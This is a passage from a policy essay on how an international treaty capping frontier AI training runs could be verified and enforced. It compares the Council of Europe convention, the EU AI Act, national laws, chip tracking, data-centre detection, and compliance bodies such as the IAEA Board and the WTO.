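The convention would do little about training runs. It has no compute threshold, and Article 3 leaves out national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, and mostly excludes research on systems not yet available for use. Parties can also choose how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to them directly, Ukraine has declared that it will take "other appropriate measures", and the EU has declared that it will use its AI Act.

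Hoxtell (2025) expects in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* that the exemptions will limit the convention's effectiveness. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* concludes more broadly that future UN negotiations may not produce a binding treaty. That may be too pessimistic about a narrower treaty. A cap on a few very large training runs would require more of the United States and China than this convention does, but much less of everyone else.

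On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom but not China. Only the EU had ratified. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the five. Even if the other four came in December 2026, the convention would not enter into force before April 2027.

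Portfolio suggests that governments hesitate to ratify partly because ratification takes domestic work and would start the conference's monitoring. They also get some credit just for signing. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a signatory must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose before it has decided whether to ratify, but this duty is light because the treaty's text is so general.

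### How the European Union differs

A company in the EU can often go to its own country's courts and demand that the government keep its treaty promises, which it can't do under most treaties. In 1960 Dutch customs charged the transport company Van Gend en Loos an 8% duty on a chemical from West Germany. The duty had been 3% when the treaty founding the European Economic Community came into force, and Article 12 of that treaty forbade members to raise duties on trade with one another.

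The company sued, and a Dutch tribunal asked the European Court of Justice whether a private company could rely on Article 12. In 1963 the Court ruled that it could, despite objections from the Dutch, Belgian and West German governments. Lawyers call this principle direct effect.

West Germany would probably not have started a dispute over one shipment, but the company had money at stake. The ruling also made national judges officials of the treaty without requiring national parliaments to legislate. If the Dutch government lost, the order would come from a Dutch court, and Dutch officials were used to carrying out such orders.

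American courts are more cautious. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the cases of 51 Mexican prisoners because police had not told them they could contact their consulate. One of them, José Medellín, was on death row in Texas. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court agreed that the United States had an international duty to comply, but held that American courts could not enforce the ruling without an Act of Congress. Texas executed Medellín that August. The drafters of an AI treaty should therefore expect its cap to have no effect on American companies until Congress passes a law to implement it.

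Direct effect would be less useful for enforcing a training cap anyway. Van Gend en Loos sued to avoid a tax, but a company that wants to train a large model has no reason to invoke a rule against it. A competitor might, if a court would hear the case, but enforcement would mostly fall to a public authority.

The EU's regulator is the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model and order its withdrawal from the market. A company can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice.

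Even so, the AI Act mainly regulates access to the European market. It generally doesn't apply to research and development before a model goes on sale or into use. A company that trained a huge model in Texas and used it only in its American offices could stay largely outside the Act. The EU has gone further than any other treaty-based system in creating officials, but they have no power to license training runs.

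### What national law contains in late 2026

A treaty that relied on national regulators would start from the following laws.

| Jurisdiction | Main rules on advanced models | What they cover | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act | General-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| United States (federal) | No frontier AI statute, but a voluntary accord | Companies that signed | None in law |
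| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, including post-training | Up to $1 million per violation |
| China | Measures on generative AI services, since August 2023 | Services offered to the public in China | Can include suspension of the service |
| United Kingdom | No frontier AI statute | – | None |

None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before a training run. California makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is broadly similar. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so the California and New York laws may not last.

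China comes closest to Belfield's control over releases, because many public AI services need a security assessment and registration before they launch. But the checks focus on the content a service might produce, not on whether the model could help someone build a weapon, and the rules exempt research that is not offered to the public.

The United Kingdom has a well-regarded AI Security Institute, but no law requires developers to let it test their models. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield et al., December 2024) advised the government to rely on assurances from foreign regulators where it could, and to keep emergency powers over foreign companies. The government's September 2026 AI update listed no frontier AI bill, so Britain still has no regulator to give or receive such assurances.

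Trager and colleagues wrote in 2023 that national licensing, or a close substitute, was likely to appear in the coming years. Three years later, an organisation applying their example standards would have to refuse certificates to all four powers. Certification can pressure a weak regulator to improve, as it did in Mexico, but it can do little for a treaty whose leading members have no regulator with the relevant authority.

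In principle, the gap is easy to close, because only a few countries host training runs near the frontier. A short statute in the United States and another in China would cover most of those runs, but it is unclear whether either government wants to pass one.

### When the state is the developer

Role splitting works well when a government wants what the treaty requires. Nearly every government wants to stop its citizens from making nerve gas, so its police will readily enforce a ban. Role splitting fails when the government itself breaks the treaty. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017, but no Syrian prosecutor was going to charge the air force.

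Trager and colleagues exclude AI built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. They expect the serious risks to appear first in civilian systems, and think military arms control would be slower. National laws often have a similar gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that exemptions for defence and national security recur across its sample, and that governments often regulate these uses through unpublished rules.

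This exclusion would be hard to maintain in a treaty that capped training, because a company can sell the model from a single training run to both office workers and an army. If the cap applied only to civilian runs, a government could move the next run into its defence ministry. MIRI's agreement avoids this by forbidding parties from conducting such runs themselves as well as from permitting them, but a national regulator would still have to enforce the rule against its own government.

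A regulator can also trust an important company too much without orders from above. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and other countries largely relied on the FAA's approval. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the model the day after the second crash, and many other countries followed before the FAA did.

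Foreign regulators could correct the FAA's mistake because banning an aircraft keeps it out of their countries' airspace. If an American regulator approved a dangerous training run, China could ban the finished model from its market, but the run would already have taken place and the model would still exist. An AI treaty therefore couldn't wait until a product reached the border to check national regulators' work. Other states would need to know what was happening in the data centre during the run.

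## How inspectors find out what a state is training

If a company refuses to let a national regulator's inspectors in, the inspectors can get a warrant and return with police. Under a treaty, Chinese inspectors could enter a data centre in Texas only because the United States had agreed to let them in. If a guard turned them away, they could report the refusal but could not call on police to get them inside.

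Some national inspectors work on site routinely, whether or not anyone suspects a violation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. States can also agree in advance to intrusive inspections by outsiders, and many have done so for nuclear material and chemical weapons.

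### Nuclear safeguards

The NPT obliges every member without nuclear weapons to make a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The state declares all its nuclear material, keeps accounts of it and reports each change to the agency. Inspectors visit to compare the accounts with the material. They count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, take samples and attach seals that show whether anyone has opened a store since the last visit. The agency has over 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals in place, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote. It aims to notice within about a month if 8 kilograms of separated plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, has gone missing.

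Routine inspections mostly check what a state has declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in order. Iraq was meanwhile running a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at the same site.

The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must also report on uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can also visit these and other places, usually on 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces for invisible traces of uranium. More than 140 states have a protocol in force.

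But each state has to accept the protocol separately, and it may stop cooperating later. Iran applied the protocol from 2016 until February 2021 under its nuclear deal with the United States and other powers. In 2023 it barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors, as its safeguards agreement allowed.

Decades of nuclear inspections in Japan and Germany reveal little about whether the United States and China would open their most important AI laboratories to each other. The United States and China are among the five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, so they don't have to accept full safeguards, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects only the civilian facilities they choose to offer. The United States and Russia did carry out hundreds of inspections of each other's nuclear forces in the first few years of START I, a 1991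 arms reduction treaty, but China has never accepted such inspections of its forces.

### Challenge inspections of chemical sites

The United States and China both accept inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. OPCW inspectors routinely visit the chemical plants that members declare. The convention also lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not.

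The inspected state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote against it within 12 hours. The state can still take up to four and a half days after the inspectors reach the country to let them into the site, although they can watch the exits in the meantime. It may also cover secret equipment and log off its computers.

On paper, this right comes close to a search warrant, but Scher notes that no state has ever used it. After the Salisbury poisoning in 2018, for example, Britain blamed Russia and asked the OPCW to identify the nerve agent, but it did not demand an inspection inside Russia. An accuser may fear that inspectors will arrive too late to find evidence, and that a clean report will then embarrass it.

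The right to demand an inspection may still deter some cheating, since no government can be sure its rivals will never use it. But while police carry out search warrants every day, nobody knows whether a major power would open a secret site on demand.

### Declaring and tracking chips

An AI treaty could follow the same steps with chips in place of uranium. Advanced chips are expensive and easy to count, and only a few factories make them.

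Article V of MIRI's agreement gives each party 120 days to find every cluster above the sixteen-H100 limit and bring it into a declared facility. The party must register the location, type and number of the chips, and update the register every 90 days. It must give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and broken chips stay on the register until someone certifies their destruction.

The definition of a cluster has to stop people from evading the limit by spreading out their chips. Three servers with eight H100s each in one building count as a single cluster, and so do chips that are far apart if they work on the same task. The draft treaty uses the same definition. In a note to the treaty, If Anyone Builds It says that sixteen chips is twice the limit the book calls clearly safe, but is probably still safe for some time.

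An appendix to the agreement would have authorities register clusters above 10,000 H100s on day 1, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but would give them two years for the smallest. The order is sensible because these periods roughly match the time each cluster would need to reach 10^24 FLOP. However, the two-year period contradicts the 120-day deadline in Article V. Unless the drafters extend that deadline for small clusters, many parties will be in breach a few months after joining.

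Under Article VI, monitors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. This looks feasible because the supply chain is narrow, which Belfield's plan also relies on. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

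Taiwan could hardly sign a treaty alongside China. But the IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips. Mainland China's own chip industry is growing, and monitors there would need Beijing's continuing cooperation.

### Monitoring what the chips do

Declared chips need closer monitoring than plutonium in a sealed store, because they can do permitted work one day and forbidden training the next. Article VII therefore provides for continuous monitoring inside data centres. Possible methods include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and sensors for power, heat and network traffic. The operator would declare what its chips had done, and inspectors would rerun some of that work to check that the results matched. If they could not rule out forbidden training, the chips would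 have to stay off.

Training a model takes much more traffic between chips than answering users' questions does, at least with the methods of 2025. Inspectors could therefore insist on slow network cables, a simple check that would make a large training run impractical.

Sensitive facilities, such as those of armed forces and intelligence agencies, might have more automated checks and give foreign inspectors less access. Governments would probably insist on this, but a government that wanted to break the treaty would probably do so at such a facility.

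*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 methods of controlling chips by how close they are to use. On-site inspection, electricity monitoring and the records that cloud companies keep for billing are ready now. Software can also recognise AI training from power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has shown that it would still work if the operator disguised the training.

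Checks on a chip's location could be possible fairly soon. A server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

The methods that a treaty needs most are further from being ready. One is a secure counter of the operations each chip performs. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware. Another is a proof of training, in which the developer saves snapshots of the model during a run so that a checker can repeat parts of the run and compare the results. Researchers have not yet developed a version that is both secure and efficient enough.

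Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms will take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it will take four more years before enough chips have them. Scher and colleagues hope that, once the mechanisms exist, engineers could fit them to existing chips in one or two years. Until then, a treaty body would need inspectors on site, which is labour-intensive.

These devices would not have to be unbreakable. Ansari compares them to the IAEA's safeguards, which can be adequate if tampering leaves evidence. A state's laboratories could take apart a few chips, but could hardly do so with thousands. A back door added during design or manufacture would be more dangerous, and China would have good reason to fear one in chips that American companies design.

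A national regulator would have the same trouble measuring what a chip does, but it could avoid some of it by ordering the company to hand over its code and questioning its engineers under oath.

### Finding hidden data centres

Inspectors can monitor only the chips they know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre can be before each part of an inspection system stops working. It reviews eight proposals, including MIRI's agreement, and lists 15 kinds of measure for preventing the misuse of monitored chips, 11 for keeping new chips inside the system and only eight for finding chips that are already hidden. Two of the proposals include no measures for finding hidden chips.

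Koopmanschap and Barten think the first two tasks would remain manageable even under a low compute threshold. At worst, inspectors could cut the power to a known data centre, and governments could halt production at the few factories that matter. They judge only the engineering, and their analysis leaves out legal obstacles, national sovereignty, and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

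As thresholds fall, hidden chips are the first part of the problem to become unmanageable. Using permits, company documents and satellite images, Epoch AI has located the facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch looked only for large facilities, and it traced 15.7 million of the chips to their owners, so the other 85% are not necessarily hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. A small fraction of those would be enough to exceed MIRI's cap.

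A data centre stands out from above mainly because of its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. Smaller sites can use the same cooling equipment as ordinary buildings. The table combines these findings with the times and deadlines that Scher and colleagues give.

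| H100s or equivalent | Power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Deadline in MIRI's appendix | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 hours | Day 1 | A very large site with its own power lines |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | Day 1 | Unusually large cooling equipment |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | Day 10 | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 117 days | Day 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
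| 16 | 0.02 MW | 2 years | Year 2 | Nothing distinctive |

The 10 MW threshold comes from a single study, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer wrote software to recognise data centres in satellite images. The software found every data centre above 10 MW in his sample but missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that this does not prove smaller sites are undetectable, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

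Electricity records have a similar weakness. A load of 0.1 MW wouldn't stand out, because it is normal for a medium-sized business and the United States alone has millions of commercial buildings. Even large loads can be ambiguous. Scher and colleagues suggest inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter, in case a government has put a data centre inside one. If a government is hiding its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think inspectors could rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

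A state could also divide one training run among several small sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have used computers on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections, to train models with up to 10 billion parameters. It is unclear whether this method can keep up with the frontier.

Hidden chips matter less when the cap on training compute is high. Two of the eight proposals would ban only training runs above 10^27 FLOP. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would take about 32 years to reach that limit, and a cluster of 10,000 would take about three, so inspectors could concentrate on sites that satellites can probably find. But if algorithms improved threefold a year, a cap of 10^27 would have to fall to 10^24 in a little over six years to stay equally strict. More efficient chips would make the search harder still, because the same computing power would fit into a smaller building.

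If monitors kept track of all new chips, they would need to find only the chips that states had hidden before the treaty began. AI chips typically last only a few years, so this hidden stock would gradually become less useful.

### What intelligence services would do

MIRI's agreement leaves much of this search to the parties' own intelligence services. Under Article X, each party uses satellites, intercepted signals and other remote sensing to check on the others, and promises not to interfere with their monitoring or hide its activities from them. Much of the wording comes from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Coalition Technical Body must pass everything it learns to the United States and China, which also run their own verification programmes.

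Intelligence from governments has helped the IAEA, for example when it prompted the agency to request wider access in North Korea. But a government may withhold intelligence to protect a source, and its intelligence may be wrong. In early 2003 the United States and Britain insisted that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, while IAEA inspectors in the country reported no evidence that it had revived its nuclear programme, and the inspectors were right. Smaller parties to an AI treaty would need independent inspectors because they could not easily check what the superpowers told them.

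If intelligence pointed to a particular building, a party could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council calling for one. This is faster than under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the voting rule is much weaker. A chemical inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it, whereas an AI inspection would need the council's consensus. The United States and China, unlike Brazil, could therefore each block any inspection on their own territory. The inspected state would also have to approve the inspectors, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

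The United States and China have both accepted the chemical convention's voting rule, so it would be reasonable to ask them to accept it for AI. They may consider data centres more sensitive than chemical plants, but without this change the agreement's challenge inspections would be least reliable in the two countries that matter most.

Informants could reveal sites that satellites miss. Article X forbids retaliation against whistleblowers, cancels contracts that would silence them, and obliges parties to offer them and their families asylum. Paying informants might also help. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. But a Chinese or American engineer who exposed a secret military project would take a much greater risk than most of these informants.

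### Checking a ban on research

MIRI's agreement would also restrict research on better training methods, a restriction that is harder to verify than a cap on training runs. Scher cites a 2025 study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that about half of these innovations took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. The agreement would let anyone own up to 16 of these chips without monitoring.

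Scher lists 28 measures that could help inspectors. Whistleblower schemes, interviews with researchers, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements from employees would be straightforward to introduce. At companies that have declared themselves, an AI system could screen all code and alert inspectors only to possible violations, which would protect trade secrets. However, someone would have to ensure that the system received all the code and that nobody could trick it. Software that detects forbidden experiments from how chips behave needs much more development.

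Two limits on secret research make the inspectors' task less hopeless. First, perhaps only tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier research, and most of them would probably stop if it became a crime. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative. Second, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually want to test its ideas on a bigger cluster. If that cluster were monitored, inspectors could compare the team's training code with a list of approved methods.

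Automation could remove much of this advantage. If AI systems could do the research, a secret project would need chips but very few people who might talk. This is one reason Scher considers unknown data centres the hardest problem.

### What a warrant would add

Some of these difficulties arise because international inspectors lack police powers. A foreign government can photograph a building from space without permission, but it needs airspace access to fly over the building and the power company's help to see the electricity records. A national regulator can order the company to hand over those records. National police can also pose as buyers of smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues consider this very useful for finding small clusters at home but do not rely on it for checking other countries.

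Even with a warrant, a national regulator would face the same measurement problems as a foreign inspector. A hundred chips in a container look as ordinary to local police as to a foreign inspector. Ansari found no published study of how often inspectors using power monitoring would mistake other computing for AI training, a figure national regulators would also need. American customs officers and police already enforce export controls on advanced chips, yet Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

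National inspectors also face some legal limits that foreign ones don't. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the US Supreme Court held that federal agents needed a warrant to point a heat sensor at the home of a man they suspected of growing cannabis under lamps. China can measure the heat from an American building by satellite without a warrant.

Better drafting could make up for some of the missing police powers. For example, a treaty could give inspectors a right to see electricity records and let challenge inspections go ahead unless a large majority objected. But it could not make a small cluster visible, so states that wanted a cap they could verify would have to set it high enough that small clusters could not reach it in a reasonable time. To keep the cap that high safely, they would also have to slow the progress of algorithms, and that would depend on a research ban, which is even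 harder to check.

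## Who decides that a state has broken the treaty

Inspectors can report that an American company trained a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the cap in MIRI's agreement. Someone still has to decide whether the measurements are sound, whether the treaty counts all of that computation, and whether the United States permitted the run. Within a country, a court would decide these questions, and its ruling would stand even if the loser disagreed.

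Legal positivists who stress courts would look first at who decides that a state has broken the treaty. Raz thought a legal system could exist without a legislature but not without bodies that give binding rulings, and Kelsen wanted states to set up a world court before a world executive.

Some treaties have judges or arbitrators decide whether a state has broken them, and others leave the decision to committees of diplomats or political boards. Many arms control treaties don't appoint anyone to decide.

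### Courts that need consent

A state can accept the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) by agreeing to let it hear a single dispute, by joining a treaty that sends disputes to the Court, or by making a general declaration that any other state with such a declaration may sue it. About 75 states have made these declarations, but Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council among them. The United States also had one when Nicaragua sued it in 1984 for mining Nicaraguan harbours and supporting rebels. After the Court ruled that it could hear the case, the United States stopped taking part and ended its declaration.

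An AI treaty would most naturally include a clause letting the International Court of Justice rule on disputes, but the two leading AI countries, the United States and China, tend to avoid such clauses. Both joined the Genocide Convention but rejected its clause on the Court. Mexico was able to sue the United States over the treatment of Mexican prisoners because the United States had joined a protocol that let other states sue it over consular rights. The United States lost the case and left the protocol in 2005.

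China accepted compulsory arbitration when it joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. In 2013 the Philippines began arbitration under the convention to challenge Chinese claims in the South China Sea. China refused to appear, and the tribunal went ahead without it. In July 2016 the tribunal ruled mostly for the Philippines, and China called the ruling void.

That case took three and a half years, but judges can act much faster when they only have to order a temporary halt. In March 1999, within a day of Germany's request, the ICJ told the United States not to execute Walter LaGrand, a German national. Arizona executed him the same day. In 2022 the court took 18 days to order Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine, and Russia carried on fighting. So a court with jurisdiction could order a pause in a training run before it finished, though the order might have no effect.

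### How one country stopped the WTO's appeals

The World Trade Organization (WTO) had something much closer to a national court. Under the trade rules before 1995, a panel's ruling took effect only if every member agreed, including the loser. Under the WTO, a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it, and a member can't stop others from setting up a panel to judge it. The loser could appeal to an Appellate Body of seven people, three of whom heard each case.

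However, the founders kept the old rule for choosing those seven people, so any WTO member could block an appointment. The United States complained that the Appellate Body missed its 90-day deadline, treated its own past rulings as precedents and created obligations that WTO members had never accepted. The United States blocked one reappointment in 2016 and has blocked every appointment since 2017. Appellate Body members served four-year terms, and the terms of two of the last three ended on 10 December 2019, leaving one person, who could not hear an appeal alone.

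This also weakened the lower panels. A panel's ruling can't take effect while an appeal is pending, so a losing government can block it by appealing to a body with no members. In December 2022, panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium, which the United States had defended on national security grounds. The United States appealed the next month, and the rulings have had no legal effect.

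In 2020 the European Union, China and a group of other WTO members agreed to hear appeals among themselves under a little-used WTO article on arbitration, with a pool of ten arbitrators. The arrangement now covers more than fifty WTO members, counting each EU country separately, but the United States is not one of them. In July 2025 its arbitrators ruled partly against China in a dispute with the EU over patent lawsuits.

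China's participation is mildly encouraging for an AI treaty, since it has accepted a tribunal that has ruled against it. But a patent dispute matters far less to China than its largest training runs. The American blockade suggests that drafters have to protect the appointment of judges as carefully as their rulings. A treaty could let a majority appoint judges, or keep each judge in office until a successor arrives.

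### A committee that tries to help

Under the Montreal Protocol, compliance problems go to an Implementation Committee of ten parties, two from each of five regions. Any party can report another, and the secretariat can raise a gap in a country's figures. A party can also report itself, and has reason to because the committee often recommends money or technical help. A party under examination takes no part in drafting the committee's recommendation about it, and the full meeting of the parties makes the decision.

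In 1995 Russia told the other parties that it could not stop making the main ozone-depleting gases by the 1996 deadline. The committee recommended a plan that combined foreign aid with annual reports and limits on Russian exports. The parties adopted it over Russia's objection, and Russian production ended in late 2000, almost five years after the deadline.

The procedure has dealt less often with breaches that nobody admits. In 2018 scientists reported an unexplained rise in emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, and researchers later traced much of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers and emissions fell, but the parties never formally found China in breach.

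A similar committee would help an AI treaty in its first years, when many governments would miss chip registration deadlines because they did not know where all the chips were. It would work poorly against a government that had secretly trained a large model and denied it.

### The IAEA's Board

Most AI proposals that borrow from nuclear governance would have to handle hostile cases the way the IAEA does. Under Article XII of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. If the Board finds a breach, it calls on the state to correct it and reports it to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.

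The Board consists of 35 governments. Thirteen hold seats because of their advanced nuclear technology, so the United States and China are always members. The General Conference elects the other 22. Each government has one vote and none has a veto. A finding of non-compliance needs only a simple majority of those voting.

People use discretion throughout this procedure, although it looks automatic on paper. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* points out that the Statute uses "shall" at each step. The agency's safeguards department asks the state to explain itself, according to UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute. It also has to decide which violations deserve a special report to the Board. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77%. The Board expressed serious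 concern but did not call this non-compliance. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counts only six cases of safeguards non-compliance up to mid-2022.

A finding still has legal weight. *Does Noncompliance with a CSA Per Se Constitute Breach of the NPT?* (2013), a post on the blog Arms Control Law, argues that a state that signs a safeguards agreement accepts the IAEA's authority to determine whether it is complying. The IAEA's standard agreement sends most disputes to arbitration, but not disputes over a Board finding that the agency cannot verify that a state has kept its nuclear material in peaceful use. This is close to what Raz required, a ruling that binds even if it is wrong. However, the people who make the finding are diplomats voting on instructions from their capitals, not judges.

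The Board can make that finding if the agency cannot rule out that a state took material for a bomb, even without proof that it did. This puts the burden of proof on the state, which holds the evidence. An AI treaty would need the same rule, because a government could wipe a cluster's records long before anyone proved what the chips had done.

### Iran from 2002 to 2026

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. The IAEA began investigating that year. By November 2003 its Director General had reported that Iran had hidden nuclear work for many years, but its Board avoided the word "non-compliance" because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating a suspension of enrichment with Iran.

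Iran restarted part of its programme in August 2005, and the Board made its finding the next month. The Board waited four months before reporting Iran to the Security Council. In July 2006 the Council demanded that Iran halt enrichment, and on 23 December it unanimously imposed its first sanctions.

The current dispute began in 2019, when inspectors found traces of uranium at a site Iran had not declared. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance. According to a BBC report in the Saudi Gazette, the resolution added that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined later that month. The agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of June.

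| Board decision | For | Against | Abstained | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding, 24 September 2005 | 22 | 1 | 12 | 37 months after the disclosure |
| Report to the Security Council, 4 February 2006 | 27 | 3 | 5 | 4 months after the finding |
| Finding, 12 June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | About 6 years after the failures began |
| Demand for information and access, 10 June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | 12 months after the finding |
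| Report to the Security Council, 9 September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | 15 months after the finding |

None of these votes in the Board came close to failing. But the Security Council is unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), because Russia and China, which voted for sanctions in 2006, both opposed the Board's decision in September 2026. The two countries failed to keep Iran off the Council's agenda on 27 October, losing by 11 votes to two, as reported in News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). Agenda votes are procedural, so the veto does not apply to them, but it would apply to any new sanctions.

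Governments had tried to get around the veto once before. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Security Council lifted its sanctions, but any participant in the deal could report a serious breach by Iran. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and the accuser could veto that vote if it was a permanent member. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025.

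In a statement to the Board that November, the four Western powers treated the six restored resolutions as legally binding (UK government, 2025). Russia and China deny that the resolutions were restored. By September 2026 the UN committee that oversees the sanctions was paralysed (Kossaify, 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*). Reversing the default let the Western powers restore the sanctions under their own reading of the law, but the committee still needed Russia and China to cooperate.

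In November 2026 Iran told the U.N. nuclear agency that talks on inspections could not go ahead under the threat of American attack, according to *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. Inspectors should normally check highly enriched uranium every month, but they have not been able to verify Iran's 440 kilograms, potentially enough for ten bombs, since June 2025. The agency does not know exactly where Iran's newest declared enrichment plant is.

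Mehr News' *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats* reports that Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board his country would not accept being bombed while others demanded details of its sites and materials. This objection has some force for the period since the bombing, but it does not excuse the earlier failures of 2019 to 2025. A government that expected an attack on its data centres would be equally reluctant to give inspectors a precise map of them.

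### Deciding before the data centre is finished

By comparison, the record for building a frontier data centre is four months, and Finke cites twelve months for the fastest construction planned at gigawatt scale. Iran's secret plants became public 52 months before the first UN sanctions. In that time, a developer building one data centre after another could have finished thirteen at the record pace, or four at gigawatt scale. The 15 months between the latest finding and the report to the Security Council would also have been long enough to build either kind.

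The comparison is slightly unfair to the IAEA. Its Board can meet whenever it decides to, and it held back in 2003 partly to give European diplomacy a chance. Most of the delay came from gathering evidence and from governments' choices, and very little from the rules of procedure. Still, governments would have similar reasons to hold back if the state accused of breaking an AI treaty were the United States or China.

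Training can be much faster than construction. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about three hours, which is too little time for a council to meet, hear both sides and vote. The council therefore has to decide before the chips are switched on, or the chips have to stay off until inspectors are satisfied. If they stay off during a dispute, delay hurts the accused government instead of everyone else, which gives that government a reason to cooperate with the investigation.

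A body could decide within days if the question is narrow. The Court of Arbitration for Sport sends a group of arbitrators to each Olympic Games, and they normally rule within 24 hours of receiving a complaint. They can rule this quickly because they were appointed in advance, they are already in the city, and the athletes accepted their authority when they entered the Games.

Arbitrators for an AI treaty could work in much the same way on questions such as whether post-training counts towards the cap. They would need longer to decide whether a government owned a secret data centre, because inspectors would first have to find it. They could realistically aim to issue a stop order within a few days and a full ruling within three months, which is less time than the fastest data centre construction has taken so far. The procedure could therefore be fast enough, although nothing in the ICJ's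 or the IAEA's record shows that states would obey such an order.

### Who would decide under MIRI's texts

Under Article XI of the draft treaty, a party that suspects another of a breach first asks it for an explanation and, if the answer is unsatisfactory, takes the matter to the Executive Council. The Council decides by majority under Article III, and the Conference of the Parties considers the compliance matters that the Council reports to it. *If Anyone Builds It* presents the dispute process partly as a way to minimise unnecessary "protective actions", the drafters' term for measures that one state takes to stop another's dangerous AI work.

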